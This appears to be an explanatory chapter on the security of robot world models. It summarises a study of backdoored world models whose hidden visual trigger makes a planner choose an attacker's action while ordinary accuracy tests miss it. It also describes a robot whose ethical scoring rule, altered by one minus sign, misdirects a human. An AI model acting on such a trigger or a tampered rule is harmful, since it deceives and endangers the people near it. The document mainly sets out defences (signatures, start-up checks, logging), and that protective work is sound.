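Good world models are expensive to train, so many teams will download one. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, studied what happens if the supplier has tampered with it. The team that downloads the model uses its own sound goals, data and controller. The model makes normal predictions until a certain visual pattern, the trigger, appears in the camera image. Its predictions then change so that an action the attacker chose looks best, and the planner, though working correctly, selects it.

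The researchers tested this in simulation with two existing world models. One of them, LeWorldModel, supplied predictions to a planner that used the cross-entropy method. The table shows how often the planner completed its task.

| Task | Original model | Altered model, no trigger | Altered model, trigger visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 81% | 78% | 11% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 87% | 29% |
| PushT | 90% | 82% | 1% |
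| Cube | 72% | 67% | 25% |

The other, DreamerV3, was used to train new controllers from imagined rollouts. A simulated walker trained in the altered model scored 961, compared with 958 for one trained in an unaltered model, but its score dropped to 42 when the trigger appeared, even though its controller had never seen the trigger during training. Controllers and planners that used unaltered models kept most of their performance when they saw the same pattern, so the pattern alone did not cause the drop.

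Ordinary tests often miss the fault. Three of four altered models were within the normal range on every measure of prediction accuracy that the researchers checked. But the fourth stood out clearly, and a four-legged walker scored 519 instead of 697 even without the trigger.

Repairs had limited success. Further training on clean data restored the Reacher planner's normal success rate to 81%, but it still succeeded in only 8% of trials when the trigger was visible. Much stronger retraining removed the fault from the walker's model, but the walker's normal score fell to about 650. One detector recognised the trigger reliably until the researchers changed the attack to evade it.

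The study did not test a printed pattern in front of a real camera, and each attack was designed for one type of controller, but it shows that a rehearsal cannot verify the model it runs on. If the execution gate gets its predictions from the same altered model, it will approve the attacker's action, although fixed limits on force, speed and distance still apply.

### Reversing an ethical robot

Tampering with the scoring rule does not require false predictions. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed this with two NAO humanoids and a version of the ethical layer from their rescue experiments. One robot stood in for a human who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot, the assistant, knew the correct button and could walk to either one, point to either one or do nothing.

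About once a second, the assistant predicted where both of them would end up after each of these five actions. It then gave each of them a score

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores 0.08, and someone a metre or more away scores almost 1. The assistant's behaviour depended on a single line that combined the two scores:

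- With the human's score alone, the assistant was helpful. If the human headed for the wrong button, it waved and pointed to the correct one.
- With its own score alone, it was competitive. It went to the correct button itself, whatever the human was doing.
- With a minus sign in front of the human's score, it was aggressive. If the human headed for the correct button, it pointed to the wrong one. If the human was already going wrong, it did nothing.

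The predictions were equally good in all three cases, so no test of the simulator would have revealed the change. A better simulator would have made the aggressive robot more effective. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build. But a malicious manufacturer could write such a program from scratch, so the demonstration seems more worrying for robots already in use, where an intruder would need to change very little.

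The researchers suggest that a robot could confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and also argue for legislation.

### Defences during training

Adding real data is the most direct defence against accidental errors, provided the data include the actions the controller may try. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) trains its world model on both random actions and demonstrations, because either alone might leave parts of the robot's surroundings unexplored. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) adds slightly altered movements and the controller's own attempts, mostly from simulation, along with a small number of demonstrations on the real robot. But imagined examples can outweigh a few real ones, as happened with the robot that hit the glass wall. Engineers can give real experience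 more weight, or stop using an imagined transition as soon as a real one contradicts it. Real data offer little protection against a hidden trigger, because the trigger will not appear in them.

Shorter imagined rollouts reduce compounding error, and some of the methods Aminmansour and colleagues review cut a rollout short when the model appears unreliable. But a wrong value can still spread when rollouts are short. In the corridor example, every imagined update was only one step long, and the error still reached the charger.

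### Defences before and after release

A team should treat each newly trained controller as a new version, even if nobody has changed the program. It should save the controller with the world model, data and scoring rule that produced it, and test it before it replaces the old one. The tests must run on the real robot or in a different simulator, because a controller that has learned to exploit its world model will score well in that model. Keeping the previous version lets the team go back if the new one behaves badly.

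Testing each change to the controller before using it slows adaptation. DayDreamer's walking robot learned to cope with pushes in 10 minutes, which it could not have done if every change had to wait for a day of tests. A robot near people should still wait, but it can keep collecting data and training a new version in the background while the approved version drives the motors.

Release tests can also miss deliberate faults. A robot can complete hundreds of trials without a failure and still have a fault whose trigger was absent from all of them.

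Digital signatures can show whether anyone has changed a file since its release. The developer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and the robot checks that code before loading the file. Changing even one character makes the check fail, so a signature on the scoring rule would expose a minus sign added later. A signature can't reveal a fault that was already there when the developer signed the file, the case Riaño and colleagues studied, so the team also needs to know who trained the model and on what data. Training the model in-house may be worthwhile for a robot that could injure someone.

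The scoring rule is short enough to test directly. Vanderelst and Winfield pointed out in 2017 that engineers can examine and formally verify a separate ethical layer independently of the rest of the controller. A simpler check is to have the rule score a few invented outcomes every time the robot starts, such as the human reaching the correct button and the human reaching the wrong one. If the wrong button scores higher, the robot should not move. The checking program also needs protection, because an intruder who can change the rule may be able to change the check.

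Logs help the team find out what went wrong. For each decision, the robot should record the versions of the controller, world model and scoring rule, the starting state, the best few candidates with their predicted outcomes and scores, the action it chose, and what happened. Recording all 9,000 rollouts of a cross-entropy search would take too much space, but the random seed and settings may be enough to reproduce them. The robot should send the log to a computer that can add new entries but not change existing ones.

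Suppose an assistant robot has pointed someone to the wrong button. If the log shows that the robot predicted the person would lose and still gave that action the highest score, the fault is in the scoring rule. If the robot predicted that the person would win, the simulator was wrong, and the team can replay the starting image to see whether something in it changed the prediction. A controller like ActEffect's does not rehearse during operation, so the team has to keep the predictions from training. Neither kind of log prevents the first bad action. Riaño and colleagues point out that even with a perfect trigger detector, the robot still needs something safe to do next, so the fallback controller should not use the suspect world model.
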